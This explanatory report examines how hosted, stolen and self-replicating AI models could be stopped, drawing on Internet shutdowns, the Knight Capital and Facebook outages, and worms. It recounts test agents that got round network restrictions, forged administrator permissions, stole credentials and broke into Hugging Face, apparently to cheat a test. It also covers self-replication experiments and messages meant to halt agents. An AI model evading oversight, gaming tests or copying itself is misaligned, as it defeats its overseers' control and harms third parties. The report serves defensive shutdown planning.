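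Imperceptibility covers both a system's growing power and its harmful aims. Outsiders can observe a lot about the Internet because networks announce their routes publicly. Researchers could use public records to time Egypt's disappearance from the Internet to the second, and they detected Iran's subtler filtering by sending test signals. But much of a hosted model's activity is visible only to its developer and customers. Even they cannot be sure of its aims because, as Sourbut notes, watching a system's behaviour from outside cannot provide general guarantees about it.

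Defence includes weapons, hacking, persuasion and legal protection. The Internet's defenders are people, such as the activists who smuggle Starlink terminals into Iran and the groups that opposed the 2010 bill. An AI system could have human defenders too. Sourbut expects some of the earliest resistance to shutdowns to come from users who are emotionally attached to an AI, and sees large risks in letting people treat AI systems as friends or partners. Unlike the Internet's cables and routers, an AI might also defend itself.

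Expansionism means replicating or growing, and it tends to strengthen the other properties. The Internet grows because people connect more equipment to it. A worm is more strongly expansionist because it is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and an AI agent with access to its own weights could do the same. Copying a large model takes far more storage and computing power than copying a worm, which limits where the model can spread. The limit is weaker for small models and for agents that can rent or break into powerful machines.

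### Dependence on AI services

The contrast between infrastructure and an agent weakens as more organisations build on AI. A hosted model that answers a bank's customer calls, checks its transactions and writes its software is infrastructure for that bank, even if it also acts as an agent. Sourbut expects dependence to obstruct shutdowns sooner than the other properties do, because stopping the system does damage and the people it would harm have a reason to resist.

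Internet shutdowns give some idea of how the cost grows as a country becomes more connected. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* estimated the daily loss per 10 million people at $0.6 million in a country with low connectivity, $6.6 million with medium connectivity and $23.6 million with high connectivity. For a country of 90 million people, that is about $5 million, $59 million or $212 million a day. The estimates for Iran fall between the first two figures. Deloitte wrote the report for Facebook, which loses business in a shutdown, so the exact amounts deserve some caution. But the estimated loss is roughly forty times higher with high connectivity than with low, so losses almost certainly increase with connectivity.

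There is no comparable estimate for AI, but many organisations seem unprepared. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent Kiteworks had predicted. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has an interest in such findings, and the survey concerns stopping an agent, which is easier than replacing it. An organisation that has never stopped its agents probably does not know what else would fail if it did.

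Dependence on a few models also creates a risk of common-cause failure, because essential institutions that rely on the same models or infrastructure may fail together, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. A hospital whose backup supplier uses the same underlying model as its main supplier would lose both if that model were shut down. But people can delegate to a system and still keep real control, the paper explains, if they can replace the system and revise the arrangement.

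ITPro's interviewees recommend listing every process that relies on a model and preparing a fallback for the most important ones. Such substitutes make a shutdown easier to sustain, as they did in Iran. The government had spent years building the National Information Network, a domestic network meant to function when the country is cut off, and in April 2026 it introduced "Internet Pro", which gave approved businesses and officials access to the wider Internet. Neither prevented heavy losses, and IODA reports that the digital retail sector collapsed.

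Madory argues that substitutes also make a shutdown more attractive to the leaders who order it, by making it less damaging. Similarly, good fallbacks for AI could make officials more willing to stop a dangerous model, but also more willing to suspend a harmless one for political reasons. That risk is another reason to limit who can order a stop, but not a reason to discourage fallbacks.

### What carries over between the two cases

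The most useful lesson from the Internet is that a system is harder to stop when more organisations can independently keep it running. For a hosted model, there may be only one. The number rises if the developer gives copies of the weights to other companies or governments, and if it publishes them, nobody can know how many organisations can run the model. The developer can keep an AI system easier to stop than the Internet by limiting who has the weights, unless someone steals them.

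Exemptions work less well for an AI system than for an Internet shutdown. Egypt apparently spared a provider that served banks, and Iran let approved users connect, without defeating the purpose of either shutdown. If the danger came from particular customers, an AI developer could likewise cut them off and keep serving hospitals. But if the danger came from the model itself, exempt hospitals would still be using a model that people had reason to distrust, so they would need a different model or a manual procedure.

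A partial stop is also less effective against an AI that can copy itself, because a single surviving copy may be enough for it to spread again. Iran's shutdowns suppressed communication on a large scale by cutting off most of the population, even though some people stayed online through Starlink. Partial stops are still valuable against agents that cannot copy themselves, since each agent that stops does no further harm.

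Agents change what people can expect from shutting down a network. Dainotti and colleagues recorded a small example during Egypt's shutdown. Many Windows computers there had Conficker, a worm that searches for new computers to infect by contacting random addresses. Withdrawing routes prevents the rest of the world from sending packets in, but some networks could still send packets out, so some infected computers kept searching throughout the shutdown. The infected computers in a botnet, by contrast, wait for instructions from a remote controller. When one botnet began a worldwide scan on 31 January, its Egyptian members apparently could not receive their orders, and they joined in after the connection returned.

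An agent that calls a hosted model resembles the botnet's computers, because it needs a reply from a distant data centre before each step. Cutting its connection stops it, but it may resume when the connection returns unless somebody has removed it or revoked its credentials. An agent whose model runs on local hardware is more like the worm, and can keep working on whatever it can still reach. Disconnecting a country, or even the whole world, would therefore not reliably stop it.

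## How is a model running in its developer's data centres switched off?

The developer of a hosted model can refuse one customer's requests, shut down the machines that run the model, or cut a building's electricity. These measures are much more direct than disconnecting a country from the internet, which does not reliably stop an AI agent. More drastic measures usually also stop more activity that is harmless.

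### Eight places to stop a hosted model

Suppose an accounting firm has an agent that reads invoices and schedules payments. The harness runs on the firm's server and calls a hosted model to choose each step. The agent then starts paying false invoices. The table shows where someone could intervene. The times are rough estimates for cases where the equipment works and somebody has already decided to act.

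| Where | What stops | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | One customer's requests | Seconds, or when an existing login expires | The model, for everyone else |
| Programming interface | All customers' requests | Seconds to minutes | The developer's own use of the model |
| Inference servers | The model itself | Minutes | Training, harnesses, and programs that agents have started |
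| Agents and their credentials | Agents' access to other systems | Minutes to days | The model, and actions already under way |
| Training jobs | Changes to the weights, and any agents in the training run | Seconds to minutes | Saved copies and the customer service |
| Cloud provider | Every machine rented from that provider | Minutes to hours | Machines elsewhere |
| Network link | Traffic in and out of one data centre | Seconds | Everything inside the building |
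| Power supply | All computing in the building | Almost at once | Other buildings |

Suspending an account suits misuse by a single customer. Many services check a customer's key once and then issue a temporary pass, so a suspended customer may be able to keep using the model until the pass expires. The customer may also open another account.

Closing the programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests, shuts out all customers at once but does not affect the developer's own work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's research systems, so suspending accounts or closing the API would not have stopped them.

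A hosted model usually runs as many identical copies. Control software keeps a set number running and replaces any that fail, so if an operator ends one copy, another may start within minutes. To stop the model, the operator has to set the required number of copies to zero at every site.

Once the model stops answering, the accounting agent cannot choose its next step. Cancelling the agent's key to the bank also prevents new payments, but the developer usually cannot cancel it because the bank issued it. Stopping an agent with access to ten services this way may therefore mean contacting ten organisations.

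Training jobs matter because a model in training may already be acting as an agent. OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in describes an agent that tried to get around its network restrictions during a training run on 8 May. Interrupting training is fairly cheap. If a run uses 20,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each and saves its progress hourly, stopping it loses at most $60,000 of work. Leaving the chips idle costs another $60,000 an hour, or about $1.4 million a day, so the total cost depends mainly on how long the investigation takes.

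Many developers rent machines from a cloud provider, which can close the developer's account. The provider's staff have their own tools and passwords, so closing the account might work even if an agent had locked the developer out. But the provider may not know which machines run which model, and closing the account could also switch off the developer's monitoring.

Cutting a data centre's network link protects outsiders immediately and preserves the contents of the machines' memory for investigators, but the operators may lose remote access too. Cutting the power also stops the programs, though the model's weights stay on disk. Data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the grid fails, so someone has to disconnect those as well.

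Most of these stops are commands sent through the control plane, the developer's own management software, so the fault that makes a stop necessary may also block it.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, a routine maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another, and its engineers discovered how much their tools depended on the company's own network. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to the system that manages the capacity of its backbone, the tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable that link its computing sites. According to Communications of the ACM, a bug stopped the company's tool for blocking dangerous commands from catching this one.

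Facebook's domain name servers then made the problem worse. Each was set up to withdraw its own Internet addresses if it could not reach the data centres. This rule makes sense when one server has a bad connection, because users then reach a healthy server instead. This time every server had lost its connection, so they all withdrew their addresses and nobody could find them, even though they were still working.

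The engineers' repair tools needed the same network and name servers. According to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021), staff lost email and internal messaging, and their digital badges no longer opened the offices. CircleID (2021) quotes an employee who told NBC News, "Everyone is just sort of standing around." A separate emergency network was also down. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. Uptime Institute puts the outage at more than six hours and ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, at more than seven.

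A command to stop a dangerous program would have needed much the same tools, though nobody at Facebook was trying to send one. The machines still had power, and if one of them had been running a harmful job, the engineers could not have ended it remotely, although the broken network would have kept the job from reaching most of the outside world.

One remedy is a separate channel for stop commands, with its own network equipment, addresses and credentials. But a single fault can disable both the main network and a backup channel, as happened at Facebook. Drills on a working network cannot reveal this weakness, so at least some drills should start by disconnecting the main network.

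### Permissions that expire

A stop command works only if it reaches the agent, so a broken connection leaves the agent running. A developer can instead let the agent act only while it holds a time-limited permission, which a separate service keeps renewing as long as nobody objects. If the service fails, the connection breaks or the staff refuse to renew, the permission lapses and other systems reject the agent's requests. This design is fail-safe, like the dead-man handle on a train.

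If each permission lasts ten minutes and the agent renews it every five, the agent will halt between five and ten minutes after the operators begin to refuse renewals. A breakdown of the renewal service that lasts less than five minutes won't halt any agents, provided that they keep retrying. A longer breakdown would halt some agents that were doing nothing wrong, and one as long as Facebook's would halt them all.

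A permission that lasted a day would outlast most breakdowns, but it would also give a dangerous agent more time to act. An agent that acts every two seconds can take 300 actions in ten minutes and 43,200 in a day. Operators can reduce this conflict by also using a stop command, which is faster when the network works. The expiring permission then stops the agent if the command cannot get through.

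The systems that the agent uses, such as the bank, have to enforce the time limit, because an agent may be able to alter a timer in its own program. The agent must also be unable to issue permissions to itself. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that signed administrator permissions for one of the company's servers and used it to make a new permission. A short time limit does not protect against that. On the same server, agents had already obtained access passes that were valid for a year.

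### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Even a ten-minute permission is too long for some software. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the stock market. On 1 August 2012 the router sent millions of orders that nobody wanted. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described the accident in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* of October 2013.

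Days earlier, a technician had installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, according to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The eighth server still had an old program that should have stopped sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight had moved that function to another part of the code and never retested it. IBTimes UK's *Knight Capital Fined for $460m NYSE Trading Glitch* (2013) dates the move to 2005, so the program had lacked a working stop for seven years.

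The accident unfolded quickly:

- **From about 8 am:** the system sent staff 97 automated emails about an error in the router. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them.
- **9:30 am:** the market opened. While processing 212 customer orders, the router began flooding the market with orders of its own.
- **During the next 45 minutes:** staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old program on those servers too.
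- **By the time the orders stopped:** Knight had made more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. It held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. If the losses had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. But the staff did not know what was wrong, and their attempted repair spread the fault. They would have done better with an instruction to stop all trading before looking for the cause.

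An automatic limit would have been faster still. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have triggered within about a second.

American rules already required something of this kind when the accident happened. Mondaq explains that the market access rule makes brokers control erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advises other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Since January 2018, European Union rules have also required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted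 orders immediately.

Automatic limits suit trading because software can measure the money at risk in a fraction of a second. The harm an AI agent does is harder to measure, but a developer can limit simple quantities such as spending, network traffic or the number of new accounts.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, the delay was much longer than Knight's. The agents were supposed to work separately, without Internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how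 the test was scored so they could cheat. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents using an internal software server as a message board. The on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocks the server offline. Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of it, and they rebuild it. |
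| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents get around the new restrictions and reach the Internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 reports unusual activity inside OpenAI. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in. |

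Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI publicly identified itself on 21 July.

The decision was the first of the off switch's five steps to fail. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had seen the message board and could have stopped the test. On 7 July they restarted testing after fixing the weaknesses they knew about, and the agents found another within a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The decision of 27 June is easier to criticise in hindsight, since a test of hacking ability is bound to set off security alarms. But stopping a test causes little disruption, so a rule to pause whenever agents do something unexplained would have been a worthwhile precaution.

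The attack was not detected while it was happening. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came six days after the attack ended and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. The company estimates that its current monitoring, which examines the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

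The signal and the actuator worked, but the tests kept running for more than five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents gained administrator rights over part of the control plane and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. As far as the report shows, the agents did not use this access to block the shutdown, but the stop command passed through systems that they had partly taken over.

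Two other events interrupted the attack before OpenAI did. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably stopped them, but do not know why. The attack weakened but continued, and the remaining agents copied some of Hugging Face's source code the next day.

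Later on 13 July, Hugging Face locked the agents out. It did not know where they were running, but it could cut off their access because it controlled the credentials and servers they were using. When they lost access, one agent decided to wait and another posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. Hugging Face stopped the agents about two days after the first theft of data, while OpenAI took more than eight days.

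The last step, staying stopped, also failed. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left on the server to regain administrator access. OpenAI then blocked the test from running, cut off most network access, and by 23 July had shut down all work with the main model's family and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version still running.

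OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests by type, agent or task. When a serious alert arrives, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is false. The company also plans to end tests automatically if nobody answers. This is a clear improvement, because tests will stop when staff are unsure or don't respond, whereas in June the test continued.

The new procedure may still be too slow to prevent all harm. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause could take an hour. On 11 July, agents shared stolen Hugging Face credentials 26 minutes after first extracting data from its servers. It took them another 11 hours to start running their own commands there. A pause after an hour would have come too late to prevent the first theft, but it would have prevented most of the break-in.

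### Effects that outlast the stop

When Knight's router stopped, the firm still owned billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to buy, and it took its losses when it sold them. An agent can leave even more behind, because it can create accounts and start programs that keep working without it.

During the attack, agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Shutting down the agent that installed the program would not have removed it, and any other agent with access could have kept using it. Some agents also arranged for information to be sent automatically to the message board after their own runs had finished.

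In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The staff also began rebuilding whole systems, which is slower than deleting only what they had found but safer, because nobody could be sure of finding everything.

Rebuilding a server does not change what a model has learned. OpenAI's rebuild in early July erased the first message board, but within three days the main model's agents had created a new one by a different method. OpenAI had trained the model while agents were using such boards and reaching the Internet without permission, and reviews of the training data showed that training had rewarded this kind of improvised cooperation. To remove the learned behaviour, a developer has to retrain the model or return to an earlier copy of its weights.

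### Stopping other people's agents

The owner of a website under attack by somebody else's agent usually can't control the model or the machines it runs on, but can control what the agent reads on the site. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether messages on web pages could halt an agent during a harmful task. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal data or looking for weaknesses in websites.

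In the best case, a message halted 98 per cent of the agents that had not already refused the task. But the most effective of the four kinds of message averaged 47 per cent across all models and set-ups, and the least effective averaged under 4 per cent. Averaged over all messages, the rate was 46 per cent for GPT-5.2 but 9 per cent for Gemma 4.

The messages were least effective against the agents a defender would most need to stop. When the researchers told agents in advance to ignore such messages, the leading message's success rate with Grok 4.3 fell from 71 to 31 per cent of all runs. Someone who sets out to cause harm can also choose a model whose safety training has been removed. A plain legal warning halted almost no agents based on one such model, compared with 73 per cent of GPT-5.2 agents that had not already refused.

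Every message also disrupted agents with legitimate tasks. GPT-5.2 agents completed 79 per cent of harmless tasks without a message, 22 per cent with the leading message and less than 1 per cent with another. If one agent in 1,000 were malicious and the leading message halted half of those, the site would lose more than 1,100 legitimate tasks for each malicious agent it stopped.

Real success rates would probably be lower, because the researchers made sure the messages were on pages the agents read. They also ran each combination only once, and recorded whether the agent stopped but not whether it had done any harm. Lee and colleagues suggest placing messages only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. This would spare many legitimate agents, but not the accounting firm's, whose job is to make payments.

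## What can be done about copies the developer cannot reach?

Shutting down a developer's servers stops a hosted model only if nobody else is running a copy. A copy can leave the developer's reach if the developer publishes the weights, somebody steals or leaks them, or the model copies itself to other machines. Developers publish weights routinely, and insiders have leaked them. As far as anyone has shown publicly, models have copied themselves only in tests.

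### Published and stolen weights

A developer that publishes a model can later delete the download page, but not the copies that other people have made. Users can also cheaply remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests, using basic techniques, and switch off any separate monitoring, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. If somebody finds a new weakness in the model, the developer cannot repair the copies already in use.

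The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open-weight models in June 2026. By late September Xiaomi claimed the lead for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored about 46 on the Artificial Analysis index. The best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

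A gap in points is hard to convert into months, and the gap varies with the task. In a hacking test described below, an open-weight model available by early May 2026 matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March, but did far worse than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and malicious users getting practical access to it. On this evidence, the buffer may last only months, which is long enough to repair some known software flaws but not to replace millions of insecure devices.

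The best-known leaks came from people who had permission to use the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted a public download link. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not recover the ones people had already saved. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of one of the French company's models.

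Outsiders who want to steal a large model over a network have to copy a very large file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold it to 50 gigabytes a day, copying it takes 20 days, which gives staff time to notice. The limit barely affects normal use because a model's written answers are tiny by comparison. But it does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, or an intruder with enough control from raising the limit.

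### Models that copy themselves

To copy itself, an AI agent has to obtain a suitable machine, move the weights and harness there, and start the model. AISI tests these abilities separately, with tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 such tests, success rates rose from less than 5 per cent for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60 per cent for two models by summer 2025.

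AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real-world conditions. The tasks were simplified, and a real attempt would require completing many of them in sequence undetected. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping their access to it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* notes that the institute had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. This is only partly reassuring, because a person could instruct a model to do it.

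The results from summer 2025 are now old. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told each model to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model instead.

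Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, produced a working copy in 6 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81 per cent. GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B each did so in 33 per cent. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a working copy in only 15 per cent of all its runs.

The researchers also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. Without human help, it copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment.

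Every target in these tests had a deliberate, fairly easy weakness and no other defences, and the researchers had supplied machines with powerful enough chips. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after each break-in would be very conspicuous. This objection is strong for companies that monitor their networks, but weaker for home devices such as televisions, whose traffic few people watch.

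Anthropic's newest tests concern devices of that kind. On 12 October 2026 the company said small models might be months away from spreading across smart ovens, television boxes and similar equipment, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the steps needed to spread but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 completed it in a simplified test with some security measures removed, and Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that no other open-weight model tested did so.

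Anthropic expects that a model small enough to run on cheap devices will reach this level by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. The forecast deserves some caution because it extends a trend measured in simplified tests, and because Anthropic competes with the developers of open-weight models. The result also depends heavily on how hard the test is. Qwen3.6-27B, which also has fewer than 30 billion parameters, completed the sequence against the easier targets that Air and colleagues used.

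### How WannaCry stopped, and why Conficker didn't

Computer worms have spread for decades without AI, and defenders have rarely had a switch that stopped one. WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May 2017, came closest to an exception. It encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread through a flaw in Windows. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

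Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the WannaCry ransomware tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned. He registered it for about $11, hoping to count the infected computers, without knowing that the program was written to quit if the address answered. Registering it stopped new infections from doing damage almost everywhere.

Hutchins suspected that the program's authors had meant the check to hide it from researchers. Security laboratories often run suspicious software in an artificial network that answers every request, so an answer from a nonexistent address would reveal the laboratory. Once Hutchins registered the address, it answered on the real Internet too, as it would in a laboratory. This worked because the authors had relied on one fixed address and had not registered it themselves. Versions with a different address, or with no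 check, appeared within days.

This lucky stop did not restore encrypted files or protect computers whose networks blocked the address. Somebody also had to keep the address online, and attackers tried to knock it offline. A Windows update that Microsoft had released two months earlier was more dependable protection, but many owners had not installed it.

Conficker, the worm that kept searching for victims during Egypt's shutdown, had no address that would make it quit. It first appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers. Each one generated 250 web addresses a day and checked them for instructions from the worm's creators. A coalition of companies and researchers began registering the addresses before the creators could. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 a day. Registering these at $10 each would have cost $500,000 a day, so the coalition had to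 persuade the organisations that manage web addresses in more than 100 countries to block them.

The defenders controlled the addresses but could not order the worm to stop, because it accepted only instructions signed with its authors' secret key. Later versions could also pass instructions directly between infected computers. The defenders could interfere with the authors' control, but removing the worm meant cleaning each computer, and many owners never did. Hundreds of thousands of machines still carried Conficker a decade later.

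Model weights cannot check a web address by themselves, so the developer of an open-weight model would have to put a WannaCry-style check in the harness. Anyone who downloads the harness can delete the check or write another harness.

Without a central switch, defenders have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. Suppose each attempt to spread succeeds with probability p, and a copy makes n attempts before somebody removes it. It then produces np new copies on average. The population shrinks if np is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

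In one of the settings that Air and colleagues tested, copies succeeded in about 6 per cent of attempts at the third step of a chain. At that rate, a copy that makes 10 attempts leaves an average of 0.6 successors, and 1,000 copies shrink to about 78 after five generations. If removal takes three times as long, so that each copy makes 30 attempts, the average rises to 1.8 and the 1,000 copies become about 19,000. Defenders can therefore eliminate the copies without finding them all at once, either by repairing flaws so that fewer attempts succeed or by removing copies sooner so that each makes fewer attempts, but they must continue until none are left.

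### What a copy needs to keep running

The hardware a copy needs can be expensive. The largest open-weight model in the hacking test has 122 billion parameters and ran on two H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting both chips at $3 an hour each costs $144 a day. A copy that steals computing power pays nothing, but the owner of such expensive chips is likely to notice that they are in use.

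A copy could also earn money. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists selling its work on a freelancing site as one possibility. The harness could also spread without any weights and use stolen passwords to call a commercial model. That model's provider can stop such an agent by closing the stolen accounts, so this kind of copy is still partly within a developer's reach.

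These limits weaken as smaller models improve. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in 25 attempts, but its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so in 4 of 31. The even smaller Qwen3.6-27B needed one chip and did better than the model with 122 billion parameters. The samples are small, but they suggest that the amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is falling quickly.

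Anthropic's researchers also showed that several weak devices can run a model together. They connected 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a model with about 25 billion parameters across them. If each parameter takes half a byte, the model needs 12.5 gigabytes, or less than one gigabyte per box. Each box uses a few watts, so its owner is unlikely to notice a higher electricity bill.

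Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, included more than 1.8 million Android machines in 2025, according to Cybernews. In principle that is enough for 120,000 groups of 15. The real number would be much lower, because many of the devices would be unsuitable and boxes in different homes exchange data more slowly than boxes in one laboratory, where the model already ran slowly.

Internet providers could look for signs of a spreading model in network traffic. TechRadar reports that the model would have to send several gigabytes of weights to each newly infected device, and the devices would then exchange unusual traffic with one another. A model can make itself harder to detect by spreading slowly, but this also gives people more time to update their devices.

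### Finding the copies and shutting them down

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list measures that governments could prepare. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development worldwide. They rate a measure's readiness as high if no technical obstacle remains, medium if it needs significant further work, and low if it lacks even a working prototype. These are some of the measures that bear on copies:

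| Measure | Purpose | Technical readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | Find large computing clusters | High |
| Chips that report their own location | Find clusters after chips change hands | Low |
| Controls at data centres | Restrict or shut off the chips there | High |
| Restricting home computers | Reach copies outside data centres | Low |
| Securing weights | Prevent theft | Medium |
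| Limiting publication of dangerous models | Prevent uncontrolled copies | High |
| Models tied to particular hardware | Make a stolen copy hard to run elsewhere | Low |

The measures for large clusters are mostly ready, but those for ordinary devices are not. This helps with today's largest models, which need data centres, but it will help less if smaller models become dangerous. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt home computers from monitoring, unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous uses need very little computing power. A high rating also does not mean that a measure is politically feasible. Any government could technically forbid the publication of a dangerous model, but a ban in one country does not bind developers in another.

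For emergencies, Barnett and colleagues propose that cloud providers, financial services and online job sites check their customers' identities, so that a rogue AI cannot easily rent machines or earn money. These checks would be inexpensive, since banks already make similar ones. But a copy that breaks into a machine does not need an account, and one that works for a criminal can use the criminal's identity.

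Tracing a running copy usually starts with the IP address behind its activity. If the address belongs to a cloud provider, the provider can identify the customer and switch off the machine. If it belongs to a hijacked home device, the copy may be running elsewhere and routing its traffic through the device. Hugging Face had similar trouble locating OpenAI's agents in July. Barnett and colleagues concede that tracing a rogue AI could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

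A government also needs to know whose system it is dealing with before it can ask another country for help. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants identified attribution as a key need.

Emergency powers over data centres would let authorities act on what they had traced. Barnett and colleagues think an AI would be relatively straightforward to shut down if it ran only in data centres, but doubt that this would be feasible once it had spread widely across personal computers. They admit that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous systems after release would require even more intrusive measures and might fail anyway. This argument is convincing for limits on publishing the most dangerous models, because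 nobody can reverse publication. It is weaker for tracking individual AI researchers, which is also on their list and would intrude on people who had done nothing wrong.

### Last-resort options

If a hostile AI had spread around the world, the remaining options would be drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

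The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse induces 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which can destroy small components. But data centres often resemble windowless buildings with metal walls, which reduce the field to about a tenth. The power grid is more exposed because its cables are long.

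A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150 explosions, which other nuclear powers could mistake for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that the option is probably not viable, because it might cripple humanity's ability to respond while leaving the AI running on protected machines.

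The second option is a global Internet shutdown. Authorities could order the largest network operators to withdraw their routes, as Egypt's operators did, but many of the largest operators are outside the United States. The domain name system might be easier to disable, because it depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American. However, other servers keep copies of the root servers' information, so most websites would stay reachable for about a day. An AI could also bypass the domain name system entirely.

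Physically disconnecting the network would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though some routes would survive. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control of industrial equipment. Vermeer points out that a shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the Internet.

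The third option is to send other software after the AI. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply and use up the computing power that the AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies and delete them. It could run in well-equipped data centres, while the rogue AI would have only stolen machines. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they are speculative and could themselves get out of control. Restricting a hunter enough to make it safe might leave it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

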